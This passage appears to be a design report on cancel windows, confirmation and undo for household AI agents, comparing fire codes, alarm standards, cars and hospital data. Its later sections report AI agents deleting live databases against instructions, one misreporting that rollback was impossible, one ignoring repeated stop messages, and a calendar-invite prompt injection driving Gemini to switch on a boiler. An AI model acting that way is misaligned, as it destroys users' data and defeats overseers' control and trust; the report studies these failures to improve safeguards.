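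Without the delay, people inside would have no time to leave. The revisions therefore require a *lockout valve* that physically blocks the gas whenever anyone is in the protected space. The valve is supervised, meaning the system monitors its position. People who enter are protected before any alarm sounds, and they don't need to hear a warning or find a button.

A third option for household devices that act too fast for a countdown is a switch that prevents remote starting until somebody turns it back. A person who hangs washing near a radiant heater could turn the switch, and it would work even if the agent had no information about the washing. Its weakness is that people at home have to remember to use it, whereas a spray-booth operator presumably has training and a checklist.

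### Abort switches that only extend the delay

People in a room with a clean-agent fire extinguishing system may know that an alarm is false, for example because somebody burned toast next door. The gas is expensive to replace, and an abort switch lets them hold off the discharge. The 2018 edition of NFPA 2001 defines this switch as a control that extends the countdown, according to EFCOG's *NFPA 2001, "Standard on Clean Agent Fire Extinguishing Systems, 2018" Review Summary*. Pressing it therefore does not cancel the discharge, unlike "Undo" in Gmail, which cancels a message.

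One version of the switch pauses the countdown only while somebody holds it. A military specification reposted as UFGS calls for a spring-loaded switch with a guard. The countdown resumes when the person lets go, and the switch does nothing once the gas has started to flow. Pressing it when there is no alarm produces a fault signal, which would reveal a switch taped down in advance. This is the reverse of the hold-to-run button on a garage door, which a person has to keep pressing to make the door move.

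New York City's fire code describes a switch for clean-agent fire suppression systems that delays the release of gas by two minutes. The gas then comes out unless somebody presses the switch again. Only systems triggered by smoke detectors may have this switch, and it must be inside the protected area so that anyone holding back the gas is where they can look for a fire. If they leave or collapse, the gas comes out when the delay ends.

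A remote "cancel" button demands less of the user. An owner at work can cancel a command to close a leaking valve with one tap on the phone, perhaps because the alert interrupted a meeting, and the water keeps running until somebody notices. An app could follow the fire engineers' approach and treat the first tap as a request for another two minutes. To cancel the command entirely, the owner would have to look at a picture of the pipe or send somebody to check.

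Carbon dioxide systems have stricter rules. An older edition of NFPA 12, quoted by cda in *co2 abort switch*, states that abort switches "shall not be used on carbon dioxide systems". A fire protection engineer quoted in the same discussion thinks this is probably because people already get two distinct alarms before the gas is released. Another likely reason is that an abort switch gives people a motive to stay in a room that may soon fill with lethal gas. New York's code, however, has a provision that allows abort controls on carbon dioxide systems.

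### A person's "yes" does not skip the countdown

In New York, pulling the manual release handle of a clean-agent system releases the gas immediately, but pulling the handle of a carbon dioxide system still starts the full warning period, according to the provisions published by American Legal Publishing.

The person at the handle has deliberately, and perhaps correctly, decided to release the gas, but may not know that a colleague is behind a row of cabinets. The countdown gives the colleague time to leave. Neither confirmation nor delay can replace the other here, because they protect different people.

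The same is true in a shared house. If the agent asks before turning on the heater in the back room and the owner says yes from the office, that approval doesn't protect a guest who has put a coat over the heater. Comparisons between asking and delaying usually assume that the person answering also bears the consequences. When somebody else does, the designer may need both a prompt for the owner and a warning in the room.

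### Exit doors that open after fifteen seconds

Some shops and care homes have exit doors that open only after a delay, which gives staff time to reach a thief or a resident with dementia who might wander into traffic. The International Building Code, the model for most US building codes, permits such locks in certain buildings. Under its 2021 edition, pushing on the door for no more than three seconds must start an alarm and a countdown, and the door must unlock within fifteen seconds, or thirty if local officials approve.

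This countdown benefits the staff, but it makes the person trying to leave wait for an action they have already requested. The code therefore requires the process to be irreversible once it starts, so a guard who reaches the door can talk to the person but can't use the lock to keep them in.

In a fire, a fifteen-second delay could be too long. The door must unlock immediately if the sprinklers or the fire detection system activate, or if the lock loses power. After a delayed release, somebody has to rearm the lock by hand. A household lock could follow the same principle. An agent might delay unlocking the door to give the owner time to object, but a smoke alarm would have to remove the delay without going through the agent.

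### Starting an oven from somewhere else

IEC 60335-1, the international standard for household appliances, relies more on preparation than on a countdown. Before a person can operate an appliance remotely, somebody must set a control on the appliance to allow it, and the appliance must show that it is in this mode. Appliances that can run remotely without creating a hazard don't need this manual setting. The user must set the running time before starting the appliance, unless it switches itself off at the end of a cycle or can safely run continuously. The controls on the appliance take priority over remote commands.

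To start a Samsung oven from the company's SmartThings app, the user first has to press "Smart Control" on the oven. In effect, whoever presses it gives permission in advance. That person can check for a plastic tray inside, while an owner who gets a prompt at the office can't.

Permission given in the morning may be out of date by the afternoon, because somebody else could have put a plastic tray in the oven since then. Amazon's developer documentation for cooking appliances partly addresses this problem. It defines one error for an oven with remote start disabled and another for an oven whose door has been closed too long. After the second error, the user must open and close the door before cooking can start, so somebody has probably looked inside recently.

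Manuals for many portable heaters tell owners not to connect them to a timer, a programmer or a separate remote-control system, because the heater may be covered or badly placed. But if somebody leaves the heater's mechanical switch on, an agent can start it by restoring power through a smart plug. A designer who supports smart plugs therefore can't assume that the appliance will enforce its own rules on remote starting.

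### A car that watches whether the driver can object

Driver-assistance rules come closer to the usual cancel window because the person who can object is in the vehicle. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. It distinguishes manoeuvres that the driver starts, such as a lane change after using the indicator, from those that the system proposes and the driver confirms. It also has a category for manoeuvres that the system initiates itself, which later amendments allowed on motorways.

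Before initiating a lane change, the system must inform the driver, who can override it with the ordinary controls. Steering against the movement is a natural way to object and doesn't require finding a button on a screen. Unlike most household apps, the system must also monitor whether the driver is paying attention and give increasingly urgent warnings if not.

This monitoring makes silence more informative, because a driver who is watching the road and doesn't intervene has at least had a chance to disagree. An agent can't assume the same of an owner who doesn't answer the phone at two in the morning. It could check whether the owner has opened the alert, and treat an unopened one as a reason to hold the action where waiting is safe.

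The car still needs other protection, because a driver who is looking at the road may not notice a motorcycle in the next lane. Its sensors have to check for other vehicles whether or not the driver objects.

### How home platforms treat doors and heating

The federal garage door rule is strict about closing the door, because it can trap somebody. The companies behind home platforms mostly guard against intruders instead, so their voice assistants are strict about opening it. An agent that used only one of these approaches would not be careful enough in the other direction.

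According to Amazon's documentation as of 2025, Alexa could not unlock a door by voice until the owner enabled the feature in the Alexa app and set a PIN. Google's developer documentation let device makers require a spoken yes or a PIN for particular commands, so a lock could require a PIN for unlocking but no check for locking. Apple required people to unlock their iPhone before using Siri on it to unlock a door. Home automations that unlocked a door when somebody arrived could also ask for permission before running.

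Home Assistant, an open-source platform that many people run on their own hardware, requires the owner to choose which devices its voice assistant can control, including when a language model handles the requests. Its documentation gives locks and garage doors as examples of devices that people might not want to give the assistant access to. The owner grants this permission once per device and is not asked again before each command. An owner who gives the model access to a lock so that it can lock the door at night may therefore also have let it unlock the door.

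A PIN protects against a stranger shouting an unlock command through a window, since the stranger presumably doesn't know it. It doesn't verify that the doorway is clear or that the visitor is really the plumber. If the owner gives an agent the PIN so that it can handle deliveries, the agent will supply it each time without involving a person, and the platform will count every unlocking as confirmed. Platforms could avoid this by requiring confirmation from a device that the agent cannot operate.

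Heating and lighting usually have no such check. Assistants change a thermostat as soon as somebody asks and confirm the change afterwards. Since 2021, owners have also been able to let Alexa's Hunches feature act without asking, for example by turning off lights or adjusting the thermostat when it infers that everyone is out or asleep. These are among the easier household actions to reverse. But the same generic "turn on" command sent to a smart plug could start a radiant heater, and the platform may identify the plug only by the name the owner gave it.

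### Whom the countdown serves

These rules use delays to protect people in different positions. The last row of the table adds the agent's heater, whose countdown appears only on the owner's phone.

| Machine | Whom the delay serves | What else provides protection |
|---|---|---|
| Unattended garage door | Anyone near the door | A beam or edge sensor, and reversal on contact |
| Carbon dioxide system | People in the room | A lockout valve, or a ban on use in occupied spaces |
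| Delayed exit door | Staff | Immediate release in a fire or power cut |
| Car changing lanes | The driver | Attention monitoring and sensors for other vehicles |
| Heater with a phone countdown | The distant owner | Only what is built into the heater |

In the first two rows, the warning reaches the people the machine could hurt. The phone countdown gives the owner a chance to correct the agent, but somebody asleep beside the heater won't know about it, however long it runs.

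A five-second alarm like the garage door's would not fully solve the problem for a bedroom heater either. Beeping and flashing at two in the morning would wake the sleeper, and the household would soon find a way to silence it. Five seconds might also be too short to wake up, find the light and move a blanket. It would make more sense to get permission in the evening, when somebody can check the space in front of the heater, and to choose a heater that can't ignite cloth if that check fails.

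## Cancel windows and undo in products already in use

Counts from burglar alarms, phones, cars and hospital ordering systems show what people did with a cancel window or an undo, rather than what engineers expected when they wrote safety codes. Few of these counts include a comparison group of similar people who used the same product without the cancel window or undo, so a fall in mistakes may have had some other cause.

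### Thirty seconds before a burglar alarm calls for help

When a burglar alarm goes off, its control panel usually signals a monitoring centre, whose staff may send the police. The great majority of these alarms are false. The US alarm industry therefore has a voluntary standard, CP-01, that makes the panel wait. The table shows the default timings for someone who comes home and forgets to turn the alarm off, taken from the public review draft of the Security Industry Association's *SIA CP-01-2019* (2019).

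| Time after the door opens | What the panel does | What entering the code does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 seconds | Beeps | Turns the alarm off |
| 30 to 60 seconds | Sounds the siren but sends nothing | Stops the signal from going out |
| 60 seconds | Signals the monitoring centre | |
| At least the next 5 minutes | Waits for a correction | Sends a second signal telling the centre to disregard the first |

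The standard calls the second half-minute the "abort window", which is a cancel window as this report uses the term. The standard uses "cancel window" for the five minutes after the signal is sent. The panel can't take the signal back by then, so it can only compensate by sending another one.

A siren sounds throughout the abort window, so anyone at home knows that something is about to happen. The person who set off the alarm is also likely to be near the keypad. An installer can lengthen the window to 45 seconds or turn it off for particular sensors. Fire, carbon monoxide and gas detectors don't need one, presumably because half a minute can matter more in a fire than in a burglary. The delay was unpopular at first. In Security Sales & Integration's *Standards Keep Your Alarm Panels Under Control*, an industry representative called it one of the standard's two most controversial features.

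The best-known figures on whether CP-01 works come from Phoenix, Arizona, in about 2004. According to SDM's *A United Voice*, an article in a trade magazine for alarm dealers, 80 new CP-01 systems from one dealer averaged 0.459 alarms each in their first year, compared with 0.74 for other registered systems in the city. The dealer also replaced the panels of 18 customers who had frequent false alarms, and their average fell from 2.765 to 0.647.

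The fall among the 18 customers is less impressive than it looks, because people chosen because they had an unusually bad run tend to do better afterwards, whatever anyone changes. The comparison with the rest of Phoenix avoids that problem, but this dealer's customers may have had better installers or newer sensors than others in the city.

Neither figure isolates the effect of the abort window. The dealer credited another part of the standard, which deals with people who set the alarm, leave, and go back in for something they forgot. Older panels kept counting down, and the alarm went off. A CP-01 panel detects the second trip through the door and restarts the exit countdown. The dealer's explanation suggests that much of the improvement came from removing a cause of false alarms rather than giving people more time to cancel them.

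### When almost every alarm is wrong

A delay suits burglar alarms because real burglaries are so rare among them. In McCulley (2018), in *Residential False Alarm Responses*, the police chief of Atherton, California, reported 2,439 alarms in 2016 from about 2,000 monitored systems. Dispatchers established that 1,362 were false and cancelled the response before officers arrived. Officers attended the other 1,077, and those were all false too. (The figures for 2017 add up to 116 more alarms than the stated total, so the town's record-keeping was not perfect.)

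Over ten years, nine alarms in Atherton led to a burglary investigation. If 2016 was a typical year, that is about one alarm in 2,700, so a 30-second delay on every alarm rarely holds up the police at a burglary. By contrast, if a household agent gets one command in a hundred wrong, a delay on every command holds up 99 correct ones for each mistake that somebody might catch.

The 1,362 cancelled responses, 56 per cent of the total, also show that compensation can work well if it happens before the consequences. A patrol car takes several minutes to reach a house and can turn round on the way. An agent that requested a plumber by mistake would have similar time to correct the error, but one that commanded a valve to open would not.

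Monitoring companies have had more success with a second phone call. Staff used to ring the house and send the police if nobody could explain the alarm. Under the newer procedure, they also try another number, often the owner's mobile, before sending anyone. Vector Security, a national alarm company, told SDM that this avoided 49 per cent of the dispatches the old rule would have required. This figure is more convincing than most before-and-after comparisons because the company could tell which alarms would have led to a dispatch under the old rule. It doesn't show whether anyone wrongly dismissed a real burglary.

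An agent's designer could copy this cheaply, by having the system try a partner's phone before it treats silence as consent.

Apps now let owners respond to an alarm. CPI Security, an American alarm company, says its false dispatches have fallen by about 23 per cent since 2020, when it added a button for cancelling or verifying an alarm. The company sells the product and gives no comparison group. The "verify" option is still a good idea, because with only a "cancel" button, the monitoring centre can't distinguish an owner who wants the police from one who hasn't seen the message.

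### Emergency calls from pockets and beds

Many Android phones call the emergency services if somebody presses the power button five times. Originally the phone gave a short countdown, with a loud chime on some brands, and then placed the call unless the user cancelled it. In June 2023, British police chiefs said an Android update was having "a significant impact" on record numbers of calls to 999, the UK's emergency number (Jacques, 2023, *Android smartphone update results in record volume of 999 calls*). Many were silent calls from people who didn't know they had dialled.

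Devon and Cornwall Police received 169 silent calls between midnight and 7 p.m. on one Sunday, according to a BBC report cited in AppleInsider's *Android has an emergency call false positive problem too*. A silent call can take an operator up to 20 minutes to deal with, according to 9to5Google. At 20 minutes each, the calls would have taken about 56 hours of staff time, equivalent to about three people working on nothing else for those 19 hours.

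The count covers silent calls of every kind, so it doesn't show how many came from Android phones. It also omits everyone who heard the chime and cancelled, and they may far outnumber the people whose calls reached the police. Without knowing how many cancelled, nobody can work out what share of accidental calls the countdown stops.

People most likely missed the countdown because the event that started it also made it hard to notice. A power button gets pressed five times by accident when the phone is in a pocket or bag, where its owner can't see the screen and may not hear a chime. Skiers with iPhones had a similar problem in the winter of 2022–23, when falls set off crash detection and the countdown ran out under layers of clothing.

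People can also miss a cancel window because they are asleep. PhoneArena's *Cops ask Android users to disable Emergency SOS over accidental 911 calls* describes an Apple Watch wearer who woke to find three police officers in the bedroom. Holding down the watch's side button starts a countdown to an emergency call, and the wearer had probably lain on the button and slept through the countdown. Even wearing a device doesn't ensure that someone will respond to it in time.

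Google promised guidance for phone makers and told people who were still having trouble to switch Emergency SOS off for a few days, Android Authority reported. Android later replaced the cancel window with confirmation, so five accidental presses in a pocket no longer start a call. After the five presses, the user now has to touch and hold a button on the screen for three seconds before the phone calls anyone, according to Android Central's *Android's Emergency SOS mishap is now a thing of the past*.

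CP-01 similarly requires two separate actions to activate a panic button on an alarm system, and a single button that the user must hold down does not comply.

The new Android design may also fail people who can't look at their phone, for instance because somebody is attacking them. The countdown was meant for them, but they may now press the button five times and reach nobody. The police know about accidental calls, but they have no record of the calls that people meant to make and couldn't. Anyone who judges a default by the complaints it produces will therefore tend to miss the second kind of mistake.

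### Tesla stops asking before it changes lanes

In April 2019, Tesla gave some drivers the option to switch from confirmation to a cancel window. Its Navigate on Autopilot feature had suggested lane changes on motorways, and the driver had to accept each one with the indicator stalk. With the option on, the car changed lanes by itself. The driver could cancel a change in progress by using the stalk, braking, or holding the steering wheel in place, according to Consumer Reports' *Tesla’s Automatic Lane Changing Requires Significant Driver Intervention* (2019).

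Tesla supported the feature by reporting that its cars had completed more than 9 million suggested lane changes and driven more than 66 million miles with Navigate on Autopilot in use. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s new Autopilot feature is dumber than human drivers* objected that the mileage was far too small to draw any conclusions about deaths. By the newspaper's figures, about 1.09 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so less than one death would be expected in 66 million miles of ordinary driving.

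The 9 million figure has a more basic problem. Tesla published it in the same announcement that introduced unconfirmed lane changes, so except for any made in early testing, the lane changes it counts must have happened while drivers still had to approve each one. The figure is therefore evidence about lane changes with confirmation. It also counts only completed lane changes, leaving out the suggestions that drivers turned down. The number of rejected suggestions is what a designer would most want to know before removing the confirmation step.

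Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, tried the new option on public roads in Connecticut. It found that the car cut in front of others without leaving enough space and sometimes overtook on the wrong side. The driver often had to step in. The car had particular trouble with vehicles approaching fast from behind. Jake Fisher, who directed the testing, complained that drivers "constantly have to be one step ahead of it".

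Consumer Reports gave no count of interventions in its announcement, and its testers were professionals looking for faults, so its report can't show how often ordinary drivers cancelled a lane change or failed to. It does show how demanding a cancel window can be, even for someone who is awake and holding the controls. A driver who confirms a lane change can choose when to look in the mirror, but one who may have to cancel it has to keep looking, because the car controls the timing. If another car is 60 metres behind and closing at 15 metres a second, the driver has four seconds to see it, understand what the Tesla is doing and cancel the lane change.

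The driver's attention has since become the main issue. In 2021, Tesla began using a camera inside the car to monitor drivers. In December 2023, it recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger warnings, after the national road safety regulator concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also changes lanes without asking. In October 2025, the regulator opened an investigation into traffic violations by that system, covering about 2.9 million cars. It is examining, among other things, whether drivers had enough warning or time to respond. UN Regulation 171 also allows a car to act first only if the car monitors the driver's attention.

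### How soon doctors notice a wrong order

Hospitals have much better data on how people correct themselves. A doctor who orders a drug on a computer can easily have the wrong patient's record open. If the doctor notices, they cancel the order and place it again for the right patient. The computer logs each step. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) turned this pattern into a measure called *retract-and-reorder*. It counts orders that a clinician places, withdraws within ten minutes, and places again for a different patient within the next ten. When the researchers phoned clinicians shortly afterwards, about three-quarters of the flagged orders turned out to be mistakes.

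By this measure, clinicians in four hospitals placed an estimated 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009, according to ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012). Some of the same researchers later examined 21.4 million orders that one hospital system received in 2018 (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, 2026). Clinicians withdrew 385,965 of them, or 1.8 per cent, within half an hour. Of the withdrawn orders, 11,537 reappeared for another patient, and 112,114 reappeared for the same patient with a detail changed, such as the dose. The rest included other errors and orders that contained no error.

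These people were at the screen and had issued the commands themselves, but many still took minutes to withdraw them. Spector and colleagues found that slightly more than half of the cancellations made within twelve hours came in the first thirty minutes. Later cancellations are less likely to be corrections of mistakes, because a doctor may also cancel an order when a patient improves. Even so, the pattern gives little support for the five or ten seconds that many apps allow.

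Clinicians took an average of 1.4 minutes to place the new order after withdrawing the old one. They therefore probably spent more time noticing the mistake than correcting it, as one would expect of people who knew exactly what they had meant to do. An owner whose agent has misunderstood a request may take longer to notice the mistake and to correct it.

The measure can't provide a catch rate because it counts only mistakes that somebody noticed within its time limit. If a doctor never realises that a drug went to the wrong patient, the measure doesn't include that error. It is also unclear what makes people notice their mistakes. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, reviewed 15 papers on such errors and found little information on how prescribers discover their own.

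Spector and colleagues describe the errors as near misses, which clinicians corrected before they reached the patient. Clinicians had time to do this because a pharmacist has to prepare the drug and a nurse has to give it after it is ordered. The minutes this takes act as a cancel window, though nobody designed them for that purpose. If a hospital connected its ordering system directly to an infusion pump, clinicians with the same habits would harm more patients. A household agent connected directly to a valve also lacks these intermediate human steps.

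### A click against a few typed details

Unlike the other counts in this section, the work by Adelman and colleagues included a randomised trial, with 4,028 clinicians and nearly 3.3 million orders. One group saw a box that named the patient and asked for a single click to confirm. Another had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before ordering. A control group worked as usual.

The click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16 per cent, and typing reduced them by 40 per cent. Typing's larger effect is some evidence against Raskin's objection that it makes people think about spelling. But the clinicians were typing details that identified the patient, and the patient's identity was what they had been getting wrong. The trial doesn't show that typing helps people decide whether an order is wise.

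The measure is somewhat uncertain because a prompt could reduce the count either by preventing mistakes or by reassuring people, so that they check less afterwards and miss more. Reassurance seems unlikely to explain all of a 40 per cent drop, but it could explain part of it.

The 16 per cent figure for the click is close to the 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. The two figures measure different things, so the match may be a coincidence, but both suggest that a box with a "yes" button stops about one mistake in six or seven. In the invented example of the front door, a prompt had to catch 38 per cent of mistakes to do better than undo. A prompt that made the owner type which door to open might reach that rate, but typing would take longer. If the extra time raised the cost of each prompt from 1 cent to 2, the prompt would have to catch more than 40 per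 cent of mistakes to do better than undo.

### A missile alert that took 38 minutes to correct

A well-investigated incident can show which step failed, though not how often such failures happen. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile that said "This is not a drill". There was no missile, but the correction didn't reach phones until 8:45.

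The software asked the employee to confirm that they wanted to send the alert, and the employee clicked "yes". According to the Federal Communications Commission, which investigated, a supervisor had started an unannounced drill by playing a recorded message. The recording included the word "exercise", but also the sentence "This is not a drill". The employee said they had believed the attack was real. If so, the prompt could not have helped, because someone who thinks a missile is coming does want to send the alert.

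The agency's staff noticed the mistake quickly because they received the alert on their own phones. Within about five minutes they had cancelled it in the system, which stopped it from going to more phones, but people who had already read it needed a second message. The agency had none ready, and its staff were unsure whether they had the authority to send one over the same channel. Their first correction, posted on social media at 8:20, reached far fewer people.

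After the false alert in Hawaii, nearly all the time went on deciding what to do and doing it, whereas designers of an undo tend to worry about how long people take to notice a problem. The agency afterwards required two people to send an alert and prepared a correction in advance, a precaution Gray recommended for databases. An agent that may unlock a door could likewise have the follow-up ready, including the neighbour's number and the instruction to go and look.

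### A recovery that the agent called impossible

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts.

Lemkin asked the agent that had caused the damage whether Replit's rollback function could restore the data, and it said it couldn't. Lemkin relied on that answer at first but later tried the rollback, and it worked, according to posts reproduced by LatestLY. Lemkin told Fortune that, given more experience with such tools, the right response would have been to challenge the agent's answer.

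This failure differs from any in the prototypes that reverse an agent's actions. Those systems were tested on whether the undo works, and here it did. An undo doesn't help an owner who doesn't know about it, so its button should be somewhere the agent doesn't control, where the owner can find it without asking. Similarly, if an agent reports that a valve is stuck open, the owner needs to know where the manual stopcock is.

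Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones, improve rollback, and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separation is probably the most useful of these, because an agent without the password to the live database can't delete anything there, even if it ignores its instructions. The UT Austin lecture slides *Authorization you build* point out that the freeze was only an instruction, while the agent still had working credentials.

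### Three minutes of messages saying stop

Summer Yue, a director at Meta, had a similar experience with email in February 2026. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to suggest what to delete from an inbox and wait for approval, but it started deleting. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes the screenshots, in which Yue asks at 6:00 p.m. what is going on, then tells the agent to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. The agent kept running commands. Yue had to run to the computer, and the deletions ended only when Yue killed all the processes on it, according to a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

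Yue noticed at once, knew what to do and sent a clear objection within a minute, which is an excellent response by the standards of the cancel windows described so far. The objection failed because it went to the same program that was doing the deleting, and could work only if that program acted on it. A "stop" command for a heater should go straight to the heater or its plug, so it works whatever the agent is doing.

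Yue later explained why the request to wait for approval failed. The inbox was so large that the conversation outgrew what the model could handle, and the program replaced the earlier part with a summary that left out the instruction. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, where no summary was needed. Anyone who tests an agent's confirmation rule in one room of a house for an afternoon could be misled in the same way.

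### Delayed deletion that one route skipped

Railway, which hosts applications and databases for other firms, is the clearest case of a company adding a cancel window because of an agent. By early 2026, a customer who deleted a storage volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* explains that only an administrator can delete a volume, and that the system then schedules the deletion, emails the administrators, and waits until somebody cancels or the time runs out.

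If something goes wrong during the process, the system also clears the scheduled deletion and reports the error, so a crash leaves the data in place. Gmail, by contrast, sends a delayed message even if the browser crashes. Each company chose the mistake that is easier to correct, since a customer can delete a volume again but can't recover one that is gone.

But the delay applied only to the website. Programs can also send commands to Railway directly, through its API, and a deletion sent that way took effect at once. On 13 April 2026 a customer trying to fix a fault used the API to delete one of two volumes and picked the one with the company's live data. A Railway employee replied in the resulting thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), that the deletion was permanent and that the 48 hours covered only the website.

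Later that month an AI agent did the same to another customer, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported the founder's statement that a coding agent had removed the company's live database and its backups with a single command. Railway agrees on the main points in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). The company says that the agent had been working on something unrelated, found a password-like token on the user's computer, and used it to send the deletion command. The token gave access to everything in the account.

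Railway recovered the data from separate backups that it keeps in case of fire or hardware failure and that customers can't normally see. The reply to the earlier customer therefore looks doubtful, since those backups are supposed to exist for everyone and the thread shows no attempt to use them. Customers who don't know whom to ask can permanently lose data that could, in principle, be recovered.

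Railway had built its 48-hour delay into the website, so the agent's deletion command skipped it, much as some carbon dioxide discharges bypassed the panel that ran their countdown. Within days, Railway extended the delay to deletions sent by programs, and *Changelog #0288* (2026) gives the agent's deletion as the reason.

The longer window has brought some inconvenience. *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* describes a customer who couldn't reinstall a service because the old volume still counted towards the account's storage limit during its 48 hours. *Detached volumes can't be deleted* describes another, meirelon, who saw a deleted volume still on the list, concluded that the command had failed, and kept repeating it. meirelon withdrew the complaint after Railway explained. Repeating a deletion does no harm, but if a heater starts after a two-minute delay, an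 owner who sees nothing happening might press the button again or switch on a different heater as well.

There are no figures on how many deletions customers have cancelled since the change. Railway could easily count the cancellations and measure how many hours each customer took to cancel, and that data would be more useful to other designers than the incident.

### The undo button that destroys work

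An undo command can itself destroy work. Cursor, a popular program for writing code with an AI agent, shows the buttons "Undo All" and "Keep All" side by side after the agent has edited several files. In early 2026 a user reported losing code by clicking the wrong one, in a thread called *Undo All in multi-file edits is too easy to trigger*. The button acts immediately, with no confirmation step. In another thread, *Undo All confirmation*, a user describes aiming for the chat box, hitting the button two millimetres above it, and losing more than an hour's work. The usual keyboard shortcut for undo sometimes restored the changes, but not always.

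The reply to the first report calls this a known problem and suggests three places where older copies of the files might survive. Both users asked for a confirmation box. Platt and Raskin would probably have proposed a reliable way to undo the undo instead, which seems right for files. The button should work like any other command that discards something.

These threads come from people who were annoyed enough to write, so they don't show how common the accident is. In a house, reversing a batch of physical commands deserves at least as much care as issuing them. After an agent has prepared a home for frost, one tap on "Undo all" might turn the water back on and the heating off.

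### Locks and heating

There are few well-documented cases of an agent wrongly opening a lock or starting a heater in everyday use. The closest equivalents involve automatic updates, which also install without asking. In August 2017, LockState sent several hundred smart locks an update meant for a different model, which took the locks offline and disabled their keypads. LockState couldn't send a correction because the update had broken its only connection to the locks. Customers had to post part of the lock back or wait for a new one, and use a metal key in the meantime.

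In January 2016 a software fault drained the batteries of some Nest thermostats and left homes without heating in winter. The update responsible had gone out in December, so an undo window of minutes or even days would have closed before any homes got cold. Owners had to recharge and restart the thermostats by hand.

In a 2025 demonstration, security researchers hid instructions in a calendar invitation that caused Google's Gemini assistant to open shutters and switch on a boiler. They staged the attack in an apartment set up for the purpose, so it shows only that such an attack was possible. Google responded with several protections, including more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions.

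The shortage of cases is weak evidence that these mistakes are rare. A company that loses its database finds out within minutes and may well post about it. But if an agent unlocks a door at three in the morning and locks it again at four, the household will probably not find out unless somebody reads the log.

Lock makers have those logs and could use the hospitals' method. They could count how often an agent unlocks a door and the owner relocks it from the app within ten minutes, before anyone goes through. They could then phone a sample of those owners to find out how many of the unlockings were mistakes. The count would miss errors that owners slept through, just as the hospital measure misses errors that doctors never noticed. But it would be the first figure on how quickly people at home catch an agent's error with a real door.
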